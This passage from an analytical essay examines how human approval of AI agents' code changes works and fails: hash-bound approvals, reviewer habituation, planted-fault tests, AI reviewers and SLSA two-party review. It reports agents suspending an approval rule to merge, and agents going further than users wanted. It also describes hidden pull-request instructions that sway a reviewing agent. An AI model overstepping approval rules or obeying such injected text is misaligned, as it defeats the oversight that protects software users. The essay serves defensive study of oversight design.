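where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. Just before the merge, the platform recalculates both hashes from the current code and evidence and checks the signature against the result. If somebody has edited a line, or a test that passed now fails, the signature no longer matches and the change needs a new approval.

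Several proposals from 2026 apply this idea to agents' actions in general. *Provable Authority* (2026) states that "the approver approves a digest, not a screen", where a digest is a hash. The digest settles which transaction the approval covers, but the person still relies on the screen to know what that transaction is. Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) address this problem more directly in *Approve What, Exactly?*. Their system converts an agent's request into a standard description of its effect and generates the text the user reads from that description. A passkey on the user's phone signs the description's hash, and the system carries out only the stored description. This comes close to Lioy and colleagues' requirement that the display and the signing device receive the same bits.

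Pollishetty and Cargill also examined ten existing systems for running agents. They could measure how firmly eight of them tied an approval to an action. In four of those, the action could still change after the user approved it.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) puts one marker in the record when an agent acted within limits a person had set in advance, and another when a person approved the particular action. The second marker requires a fresh signature from that person's passkey. An auditor could then tell the two kinds of authorization apart, which wasn't possible with GitHub's records at Bashi AI.

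### Guarded Commits

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed design for code. The person who approved a merge used to hold the credential that carried it out. Now an agent may hold that credential while a person reviews the code elsewhere, so the agent can merge without waiting for approval. The design therefore gives the credential to a separate program, the commit adapter, which merges only after checking the approval.

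The 300-line change to password resets would go through the following steps:

1. A program called the transaction manager notes which version of the company's approval policy is in force. It also notes the current end of the ledger, a log to which programs can add entries but which they cannot rewrite.
2. The system gathers the evidence that the policy requires, such as the changed lines, test results and security warnings, and stores a fixed copy under its hash.
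3. The maintainer reads this evidence and approves, rejects or edits the change. The ledger records her identity, her decision, the hashes, the policy version and the time.
4. The adapter compares the ledger entry with the change that is about to merge.

The adapter merges the change only if four conditions hold. The change must have received the type of approval that the policy requires for the route it took. The decision must rest on the policy version and ledger state noted at the start. The code's hash must match the hash recorded in the approval. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, it must have met strict conditions and made a new entry.

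When a reviewer edits the code, she approves something different from what the agent submitted. The ledger therefore stores three hashes, (H_pre, H_Δ, H_post), for the code before her edit, the edit itself and the code afterwards. Applying the edit to the original code must produce the edited code exactly, and the adapter will merge only that edited code. Any change after the ledger entry voids the approval. For an ordinary human approval, however, none of the four conditions compares the stored evidence with later results, so a company that wants a newly failing test to void an approval would have to add that rule.

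According to Bindschaedler and colleagues' comparison, GitHub's branch protection ties an approval to the changed code but not to a fixed copy of the evidence, the policy version or the route. Recording the policy version would let an auditor see which rules applied at the time of approval. GitHub's settings page could not show this at Bashi AI.

The experiments test parts of the design in isolation. The researchers generated 999 artificial workflows, some sound and others with a missing, incorrect or incomplete approval step, and their checking program classified all of them correctly. This is good evidence that the algorithm works on the faults they thought of. They also converted 271,035 records of past decisions about code, translations and writing suggestions into their format. The original content survived for 252,386 of these records, and replaying each one reproduced its hash. This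 confirms that the storage works, but it doesn't test whether a reviewer's screen would have displayed the content faithfully.

A third experiment tested how many reviews the system could safely skip. For 33,056 pull requests written by agents, reusing earlier decisions on identical changes would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. A rule that let documentation changes through raised this to 8.5%, and the outcome differed from the human decision in about 1% of the skipped cases. A similar rule for short, low-risk translations did badly, because people had edited an estimated 63% of the translations it let through. The ledger made it easy to trace these disagreements to that rule.

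Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare the design with a deployed approval system such as GitHub's, and they say their results show that the design is feasible, not that it is better than existing systems. The public records also contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers invented that data to test the credential check. It is therefore still unknown whether the design would prevent bad merges in practice or how much work it would take to run.

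### What the record leaves out

A guarded commit would not necessarily have prevented the Bybit theft. The design assumes that the adapter, the ledger and two other components behave as specified, and it requires the review page to display the stored evidence. If an attacker altered that page, the maintainer could read a harmless change while the ledger recorded her approval of a malicious one, and every hash would still match. Preventing this requires a display the attacker can't alter, such as a separate device. The Bybit devices show that the display must also be readable. A phone can show a bank payment in two lines, but it can't show 300 lines of code in nine files that briefly.

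Even if the display is accurate, the record proves only that the system presented certain evidence. The maintainer may have opened the page and pressed the button without scrolling, perhaps because she had approved forty similar changes that week. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording consent by AI agents, likewise notes that any signed acceptance proves that somebody agreed to a particular version of a document, but not that they understood it.

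*Anumati* proposes that agents log which policy clause they considered before each action and how they reasoned about it, and it classes their understanding as "verified" if they do. That label is too strong, because an agent can write a plausible explanation for a decision it reached in another way. Written reasons from human reviewers have a similar weakness when agents draft the reviews, as they do at Bashi AI.

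The selection and order of evidence matter too. A reviewer may reject a change if she sees its one risky line first, but approve it if that line appears on the ninth screen. Bindschaedler and colleagues list the selection and ordering of evidence as an open problem. Their ledger stores what reviewers saw and decided, but it can't show what they would have decided if the system had presented the evidence differently.

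## How much attention an approval contains

A maintainer who has approved forty similar changes in a week will probably read the next one less closely than the first. Psychologists call this habituation. People respond less to something the more often they meet it, especially if nothing bad follows. Approval fatigue is a related problem caused by the number of decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for the state in which people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". A night's rest may relieve fatigue, but a habituated reviewer will still expect the request to be harmless the next day.

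Inattention of this kind can be reasonable. If 99 changes in 100 are sound, a reviewer who studies each for half an hour holds up her colleagues a hundred times to find one fault. Inattention is also hard to observe. Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature* that a change leaves the same trace in a project's history whether a colleague understood it, clicked through it or let an automatic rule merge it. Researchers therefore infer attention from comments, delays and surveys, or plant faults and count how many reviewers notice.

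### Attention to permission prompts

The clearest measurements of attention come from the approval prompts that coding agents show before they run a command. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

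The testers had no code of their own at risk, so developers at work may well do better than 13.6%. The lack of risk doesn't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, since it applied to all the testers. But some of the fall could be due to faster clickers reaching their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check as a replacement for the prompts.

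Anthropic reports that in ordinary use, people accept 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans offer more to disagree with, but the contrast suggests that the same users still pay attention to requests that are infrequent and worth reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against treating a run of approvals as a sign of trust and attributes such runs partly to habit, fatigue and the need to keep work moving. A tool that stops asking for permission because its user has always said yes may therefore be relying on approvals given with little attention.

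Developers who read code carefully don't necessarily read approval prompts carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. The actions included reading secret files and running destructive commands. The share among less careful code reviewers was 67%, which was not a significant difference. The answers are self-reports from volunteers recruited mainly through social media and a paid survey site. But if they are even roughly right, a thorough pull request review shows little about how the same developer supervised the agent while it worked. The code under review may not show that the agent deleted a database or leaked a password.

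Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may encounter more such incidents and practices, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

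### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, asked whether people also become less attentive to agents' pull requests. They used public GitHub records from January to July 2025 to find the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents. These people had submitted 11,429 reviews. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

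| Measure | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from opening to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The comment figures compare the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience instead of the two halves. By that comparison, approvals rose more, from 27.9% to 42.4%. Most of the remaining reviews contained comments without a verdict. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest didn't change.

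GitHub records when a pull request opens and when a review arrives, so the time between them includes all the time the change spent waiting. The rise from 3.9 to 13.5 hours therefore doesn't mean that people read for longer. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had longer queues or gave agents' work a lower priority.

The researchers consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that agents' code was usually good. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approving. Or they may have become habituated and stopped inspecting closely, which the researchers think fits best. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more often but inspect as deeply as before. Approvals of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents'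 changes had not become smaller either.

The evidence for habituation is weaker than this suggests, because the number of comments depends on the code as well as on the reviewer's effort. If agents made fewer mistakes in July than in January, an equally careful reviewer would have had less to write and would have approved more often. All the agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. They found that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. But for any one reviewer, experience and time increase together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two. The fall in approvals of human-written code may also have a cause other than habituation, since developers may have given the easy tasks to agents and kept the hard ones.

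Another set of GitHub records shows human review of agents' changes becoming more common. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025 more than half of agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen close to the rate for human-written ones, about 14%. Yu and colleagues' result could still hold, since a project can review more of its changes while looking at each one less closely. Agarwal and colleagues also show that such findings depend on who counts as an independent reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author.

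Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, and 61.1% reported requiring more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The survey doesn't contradict the behavioural data, because people can sincerely hold such a standard and still fail to apply it to a long queue.

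### Approvals without comments

Thin reviews were common before agents wrote much code. In *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (LGTM stands for "looks good to me", the usual shorthand for approval), Gön, Yetistiren and Tüzün (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects and found that 64.7% had no review comments. The researchers read a sample by hand and judged superficial reviews to be 3.5 times as frequent among pull requests without comments. Those pull requests also tended to receive more commits after approval, so the reviewer had not approved the final version.

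A reviewer can read a good change carefully and approve it without comment. The engineers at Bashi AI thought their reviews mattered most when they tested a change outside the review page, and such testing may leave no comment. Gön and colleagues also found no significant difference in how often developers reopened the associated tasks. Either the superficial reviews missed little that mattered, or reopened tasks are a poor measure of what they missed.

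Review comments have since become less frequent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, from early 2024 onward. Human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand changed lines on every type of pull request, and the rate for those with no sign of AI use fell to about the rate for AI-written ones. Some of the code with no sign of AI use was probably AI-written. Even so, the decline was so general that it looks more like an effect of overall workload than of familiarity with a particular agent.

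### What reviewers detect

Counts of comments can't show how many faults reviewers miss, so some researchers plant the faults themselves. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change of about 140 lines. It contained one security weakness, a failure to check user input. In one version, this allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which a user's input becomes part of a database command. In the other, a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number. Reviewers found the SQL injection weakness much more easily. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability and let them look again, but 60 of the 146 still failed to find it.

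Other reviewers miss a weakness because they aren't looking for one. In a second experiment, reported in *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two vulnerabilities in a change and divided 150 participants into four groups. Reviewers asked to focus on security were eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities as those who were not. Adding a security checklist, even one tailored to the faults in the code, made no significant difference. The instruction is easy to give, but each participant saw it only once, and a banner repeating it on every pull request might lose its effect within weeks.

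Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. The developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, but labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect.

Participants in all these experiments worked on unfamiliar code and knew they were in a study. The best-known test of working reviewers took place without their knowledge. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota used invented names to send Linux kernel developers small patches that appeared to fix a minor problem but introduced a more serious one. Wu and Lu called these patches "hypocrite commits" and said that whenever a maintainer replied that one looked good, they immediately pointed out the fault and supplied a correct version.

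Their paper, which a leading security conference accepted for 2021, presented the experiment as proof that the method was practical. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which represents kernel developers, reviewed the messages and disagreed, concluding that those developers had caught or ignored every patch that was really faulty. The experiment involved only a handful of patches, so neither account gives a usable detection rate.

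The aftermath produced better evidence about ordinary mistakes. Volunteers re-examined 435 commits from people at the university, nearly all unrelated to the experiment. They found 64 faulty commits that kernel reviewers had accepted, of which 39 still needed fixing and 25 had already been fixed by later commits.

Critics had questioned the experiment's ethics since late 2020. In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, received a batch of poor patches from another student in the group. He concluded that the experiments were continuing, which the student denied, and stopped accepting contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. They had argued that asking for consent would have spoiled the test, and the university's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects. Kernel developers objected that the researchers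 had experimented on them and wasted volunteers' time. The kernel's safety had also depended on the researchers stopping each faulty patch in time.

### How missed faults grow with volume

The number of harmful changes that reviewers approve depends on three quantities. Let N be the number of changes in a month, q the share that are harmful, and d the detection rate, meaning the chance that a reviewer notices and rejects a harmful change. The expected number of harmful changes approved is

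N × q × (1 − d)

If a team receives 1,000 changes a month, 1% of them are harmful, and reviewers catch half of the harmful ones, the team approves 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 harmful changes a month. If agents double the number of changes and everything else stays the same, the team approves 10.

The detection rate is unlikely to stay the same, however. If the team has a fixed amount of time for reviewing, twice as many changes means half the time for each. The simplest assumption is that detection falls in proportion, so that d = c/N, where c is a constant (500 in this example). The formula then becomes

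N × q × (1 − c/N) = q × (N − c)

| Changes a month | Harmful changes | Approved if d stays at 50% | Approved if d falls as c/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 5 (d = 50%) |
| 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 15 (d = 25%) |
| 4,000 | 40 | 20 | 35 (d = 12.5%) |

In the last column, reviewers catch five harmful changes a month however many arrive, and approve the rest. Quadrupling the changes multiplies the harmful approvals by seven. To get back to five harmful approvals a month, the team would need agents that produce harmful changes a seventh as often, or about 0.14% of the time.

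These numbers are illustrative. Real detection rates may fall more slowly, because a reviewer probably finds the obvious faults in her first few minutes. They could fall faster if she stops opening the files.

An average is also the wrong measure for sabotage, where one success may be enough. If a reviewer catches each attempt with probability d, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − d^k. At a 90% catch rate, five attempts give a chance of about 41%. A project can lower the risk by removing a contributor after the first attempt, if it recognises the attempt as deliberate.

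### Twice the output and no more reverts

Evidence from one company seems to contradict this arithmetic. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests each merged, and they reached that target ten months later. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written work.

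The average pull request received much less human review over the same period. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many changes without comment. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%.

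Reviewers at the company don't seem to have been especially lenient towards AI-written changes. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments. The overall decline seems to have happened because there were too many changes for too few reviewers.

The flat revert rate may mean that most of the lost review was unnecessary. That is quite plausible for ordinary mistakes, because an obvious bug disturbs users, somebody complains, and a developer undoes the change. Better models, automated reviewers and tests may have caught what people no longer did. Because reverts miss many defects, incidents and long-term maintenance problems, He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

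A low revert rate says very little about deliberate sabotage, because somebody has to notice a problem before reverting it. Let v be the chance that this happens to a harmful change after the merge. The share of changes that developers later revert is then roughly

q × (1 − d) × v

A revert rate can be low because few changes are harmful, reviewers catch the harmful ones, or nobody notices those that get through. A saboteur tries to keep harmful changes from being noticed. The malicious XZ release was public for 34 days and event-stream's harmful code went undetected for more than six weeks, both far longer than the two weeks in which He and colleagues looked for bug fixes. Sabotage is also too rare to affect the average. Ten successful attacks would be 0.005% of the company's 196,212 pull requests, too few to show in its revert rate even if developers had reverted every one.

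### The case for letting agents review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, accepts that review is becoming a formality but, unlike those who want to restore it, would let independent agents approve routine changes and reserve named humans for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code. He argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review, from finding defects to spreading knowledge within a team, faster and more cheaply than people. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on reviews. He expects humans who must approve an agent's code to rubber-stamp it, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort.

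His description of human review fits much of the evidence. Anthropic's figures also suggest that a habituated person adds little. The company's automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The human testers caught only six that the check had allowed, so using both would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. In *CyberDual* (2026), AI reviewers also caught between 85% and 91% of the flaws planted in code.

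But these results don't cover what an attacker could do to the reviewer. Monperrus concedes that somebody can hide instructions in a pull request that persuade a reviewing agent to approve it, and that nobody has a complete defence. Much of his evidence for agents' ability comes from bug-fixing tests, which is a different task from recognising deliberately disguised code. He also acknowledges that an agent may overlook the kinds of fault it tends to produce, a problem that two similar reviewers would share. He suggests requiring several different models to agree.

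An automatic check may also perform worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic considered the check an improvement on having no prompts, but not a replacement for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

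Adding an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily give people more time for the changes that matter. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that maintainers of GitHub projects that adopted Copilot's reviewer then reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Bots also submitted more and larger changes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review solves the problems of having more code to review. Its interviews suggest that teams often adopt AI review because they already have too much to read.

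GitHub now lets Copilot's approval replace a person's. Whether to allow this depends on what the person was contributing. If she was approving everything without reading it, an agent that catches most planted flaws would make the software safer, and the record would correctly show who had reviewed the changes. But a person who runs the code and knows what the customer asked for contributes something these tests don't measure.

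### Sign-off as a way to assign responsibility

A human signature may still be worth requiring when review is thin, because it makes a particular person answerable for the change. The clearest example is the Linux kernel's rule that AI agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, since only humans can legally certify what it declares. The human who submits AI-generated code must review all of it, add their own "Signed-off-by" line and take full responsibility. An "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool.

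The kernel also has a separate "Reviewed-by" line, in which someone else states that they have done a technical review of the change and believe it is sound, but explicitly do not guarantee that it works. Readers can therefore distinguish responsibility for submitting a change from an independent opinion of it, whereas a single approve button tends to merge the two.

Voss similarly argues that teams in companies should state in advance that whoever approves a change will be named if it fails, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Voss expects reviewers to behave differently once they can no longer assume that someone else is responsible. Colleagues would also know whom to ask if the code needs fixing years later. Reviewers seem to want this too. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share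 for human-written changes.

The objection is that such a signature can assign blame without giving control. For example, a reviewer at the company that He and colleagues studied might have a queue that has doubled because management set a target for merged changes. She can read everything properly while the queue grows and her colleagues wait, or she can keep up by approving code she hasn't understood. When something fails, the record identifies her as responsible, although management had far more influence over how carefully she could read.

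This objection largely doesn't apply to the kernel's rule, because the rule applies first to the person submitting the code. She chooses whether to use an agent and how many patches to send, so she can send only what she understands. A company reviewer usually can't control how much her colleagues' agents produce. Holding the reviewer responsible is fair only if she has time to examine a change and can refuse it without being punished for the delay. Otherwise, responsibility should extend to whoever sets the workload.

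Responsibility also doesn't deter someone who expects to disappear. The malicious XZ releases carried the name Jia Tan, but nobody has been able to hold the person behind that name to account. The prospect of blame may make honest contributors more careful, but it can't give them the knowledge that 60 participants in Braz and colleagues' study lacked even after a warning.

### Asking for fewer approvals

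The most direct remedy is to stop asking people to approve changes they will not read, but it is hard to choose which approvals to keep. Pollishetty and Cargill simulated sessions in which each prompt made a careless approval more likely. Under a policy that required approval only for payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that needed no approval. The fatigue rates were assumptions, so the exact figures mean little, but fewer prompts clearly help only if the remaining prompts cover what an attacker would do.

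According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), screening requests by risk was the only approach that promised both high security and little fatigue, but no product yet used it. Anthropic has since made a similar automatic check the default in Claude Code for most individual and small-team users.

A company could require human approval for code changes that affect logins, payments, permissions and build scripts, and let automated checks handle the rest. Whether a change needs approval should depend on which files it affects, because the agent's summary may be wrong. But an attacker who knows the rules will target the exempt files, and the XZ backdoor was hidden in what looked like test data. Having people review a random sample of exempt changes would make this riskier for the attacker. Voss adds that automatic merges should remain recognisable as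 automatic, so that nobody later mistakes them for merges a person approved.

### Limiting how much each reviewer approves

A limit on each reviewer's workload protects the time available for the remaining approvals, but large organisations will resist it because of the number of reviewers they would need. Anthropic reported merging more than 30,000 changes a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full day's work for 625 people. If engineers spent an hour a day on reviews, which is about what Monperrus's figures imply, it would take 5,000 engineers. A company that can't supply those hours has to merge fewer changes, combine them or admit that nobody reads most of them. Monperrus and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside those for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go without human review.

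Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the agents' pull requests, and auditing anyone who gives a long run of approvals. They tested neither idea. Rotation may counter habituation, but it also replaces people who know the code with people who don't. Long runs of approvals are weak evidence of carelessness when most changes are good. If 97% of changes deserve approval, a perfectly careful reviewer has about a 22% chance of approving the next 50 in a row. The audits could still help in choosing whose work to recheck.

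### Testing reviewers with planted faults

A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting faults. Airports do something similar when their X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage. The company would occasionally put a harmless-looking but faulty change in a reviewer's queue, have the system block it from merging, and reveal the fault after she decides. This might also counter habituation, because reviewers would find faults more often.

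Unlike the Minnesota researchers, the company should tell reviewers that the tests exist and get their agreement, without revealing which changes are tests. It should also not punish reviewers for their individual results, since one person will rarely see enough planted faults for a fair score. If a reviewer catches 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. Pooling a whole team's results gives a more precise figure, which the company can compare between quiet and busy weeks to see how quickly detection falls as the workload rises.

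The tests measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. Reviewers who catch every missing limit on password resets may still miss a backdoor in a test file, so the company's detection rate for sabotage is probably lower than its score on the tests.

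## Requiring two people, and who can lift the requirement

A single reviewer can miss a fault, believe a lie or turn out to be hostile. Many organisations therefore require two people to agree to a change before accepting it, a rule known as two-party review. It limits what any one person can do, including someone who has stolen a trusted maintainer's account. But hosting platforms enforce the rule through a setting, and anyone who can change that setting can accept a change without a second person's agreement.

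### The four levels of SLSA's Source track

*Source*, part of version 1.2 of the SLSA framework, grades how well a project controls its code. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | What it requires | What a customer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project keeps its code in a version control system such as Git. | Exactly which revision they have |
| 2 | The platform preserves the history of each branch and records who changed it and when. | How the revision came about |
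| 3 | The platform continuously enforces the organisation's own rules, such as passing tests, on chosen branches. | Which rules applied to the revision |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches. | That no one person made the change alone |

The platform has to issue two kinds of evidence. From Level 2, a source provenance attestation records how a revision came about, including who contributed to it and which rules the platform enforced. The platform must create this record at the time the branch changes. SLSA doesn't prescribe a format because platforms store different information. A source verification summary attestation is much shorter. It gives the revision's hash, the repository and the highest level the revision meets, so a customer's software can accept or reject the code without processing the details. A revision with no summary counts as Level 0. The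 specification's list of values for the level field stops at Level 3, apparently an oversight from before Level 4 existed.

Under SLSA, a project can claim to enforce a rule only for as long as it keeps the rule on, which is called control continuity. If someone turns the rule off and a revision joins the branch while it is off, continuity has to start again from a later revision. Bashi AI, where agents sometimes suspended the approval rule for a single merge, would have had to restart its record several times in one week.

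Level 4 also requires the two people to agree to the final revision, so any change made during the review needs review too. Their agreement applies to one branch of one repository, and code that moves elsewhere usually needs a new review. The platform must show reviewers clearly what accepting the change would do, but for files that aren't plain text, such as the test files that hid the XZ backdoor, SLSA only recommends a readable display.

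### Why SLSA's authors disagreed about Level 4

SLSA put off two-party review in its Source track because contributors couldn't agree on whether to include it. According to SLSA's report on a week of work on the draft, two-party review is one of the first safeguards large companies switch on, but it can be very hard for small projects. A project with one maintainer has no second person to review changes.

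Three of the authors took up two-party review again after a revision of SLSA's list of threats. The new list showed that it was the strongest defence against many ways of tampering with source code. They made two-party review the highest level, so that a lone maintainer could still reach Level 3. They also suggested that reviews concentrate on security, to make the rule less of a burden and to avoid the impression that it requires discussing trivial matters such as variable names. The experiments on planted vulnerabilities support this advice, since reviewers asked to focus on security were far more likely to find them.

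The compromise is sensible, but it doesn't require a second person where one may be needed most. XZ Utils and event-stream were each run by an overstretched volunteer, and companies worldwide depended on their work. A project like that can reach Level 3 without anyone but the author reading the changes.

### Who counts as a trusted person when an agent wrote the change

SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. Level 4 requires either that one trusted person uploads the change and another reviews it, or that two trusted people review it. When a person wrote the code, the author is normally one of the two, so the project needs only one reviewer.

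An agent can't be a trusted person, so a change that it uploads under its own name needs two human reviewers. If the agent uses a developer's account instead, the developer counts as the uploader and the change needs only one reviewer. Attributing the change honestly therefore requires twice as many reviewers, which gives companies a reason to let agents keep using developers' accounts.

| Who uploads and who approves | Does the record satisfy Level 4? | People who had to make a decision |
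|---|---|---|
| A developer uploads her own work and a colleague approves it | Yes | Two |
| An agent uploads through a developer's account and a colleague approves | Yes | One |
| An agent uploads under its own name and one person approves | No | One |
| An agent uploads under its own name and two people approve | Yes | Two |
| One agent uploads and another approves, each through a different person's account | Yes | None |

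The developer in the second row may have read every line before her agent uploaded it, in which case two people agreed to the change. The record is the same if she didn't read it. GitHub likewise treats a developer who requests a change from its Copilot agent as the author. That is reasonable if she has studied the result, but a person can request a change and never look at it.

A company might instead classify its agent as a "trusted robot", SLSA's term for automation that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined tasks. The definition requires that no one person can influence the robot's identity or code alone. SLSA gives simple examples, such as Dependabot, which updates outside components, and bots that copy code between repositories. A coding agent fits the definition poorly because, although the vendor may control its program, what it writes depends on one developer's instructions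 and on any text it reads. But the definition doesn't mention instructions, so a company could argue that its agent qualifies.

The classification matters because an organisation may give a trusted robot a permanent exemption from two-party review. It could then apparently claim Level 4 for changes that no human had read, and a customer who saw only the summary would not know. SLSA allows organisations to add their own properties to the summary. An organisation could use one to state that two humans had reviewed every change, but it would decide what "reviewed" meant.

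### How much a second reviewer adds

Let m be the probability that a reviewer misses a fault. If two reviewers miss faults independently of each other, both miss with probability m². In practice, they tend to miss the same ones. If r is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = m² + r × m(1 − m)

The second term comes from the correlation between the two reviewers' scores, where a miss scores 1 and a catch scores 0. Each score has a variance of m(1 − m). Subtracting m² from the chance of a joint miss and dividing the result by that variance gives the correlation, and rearranging gives the formula.

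Suppose m = 0.4, close to the share of reviewers in Braz and colleagues' first experiment who missed a planted vulnerability even after a warning.

| Correlation r | Both reviewers miss | Chance that the second catches what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0% |

Reviewers' misses can be correlated even if the reviewers don't influence each other. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer misses 70%. The average miss rate is still 40%. But 1% of the easy faults and 49% of the hard ones get past both reviewers, or 25% overall, which gives a correlation of about 0.38. Shared information raises the correlation further. Two people who rely on the same agent-written summary can be misled together, as Bybit's signers were by the same false page.

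A second review also takes time. Suppose a team has a fixed number of hours for review and its reviewers' detection rate falls in proportion to the time they spend. A reviewer who catches 60% of faults would then catch 30% in half the time. Two such reviewers would both miss 49% of faults (0.7²), even if their misses were independent, while one reviewer with the full time would miss 40%. Adding the second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 37%. Requiring two people may still be worthwhile as a defence against a hostile insider, who could otherwise act without anyone else's agreement.

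A company that plants faults to test its reviewers can estimate r by giving the same faults to both reviewers in a pair. If each reviewer misses 40 out of 100 faults and both miss the same 28, then r = (0.28 − 0.16) / 0.24 = 0.5. If r is high, the company could pair people with different expertise, or hide the first reviewer's comments until the second has finished.

The formula assumes that two people each examine a change and might overlook something, so it doesn't apply when one attacker holds both accounts. That attacker gives both approvals, and the malicious change goes through every time. Even r = 1 would give a probability of only 0.4, because the formula still assumes that somebody reviews the change. The risk in this case depends on the chance that the attacker gets both credentials. If a is the chance of stealing one, and b is the chance of stealing the other once the attacker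 has the first, that chance is a × b. The second account adds little protection if b is close to 1.

### How an attacker supplied both approvals at LiteLLM

The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM shows how easily an attacker can use one credential to get another. In March, attackers had uploaded malicious versions of the tool directly to PyPI. LiteLLM, the company that makes the tool, then rebuilt its release pipeline with isolated environments and "stronger security gates", according to its *Security Update*. In October, the attacker made the rebuilt pipeline produce a malicious version.

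*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), the company's own report, describes LiteLLM's experimental platform, where AI agents opened pull requests. For access to GitHub, the platform held a token from the account of the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, who could change anything in the organisation. A separate account with few permissions would have been enough.

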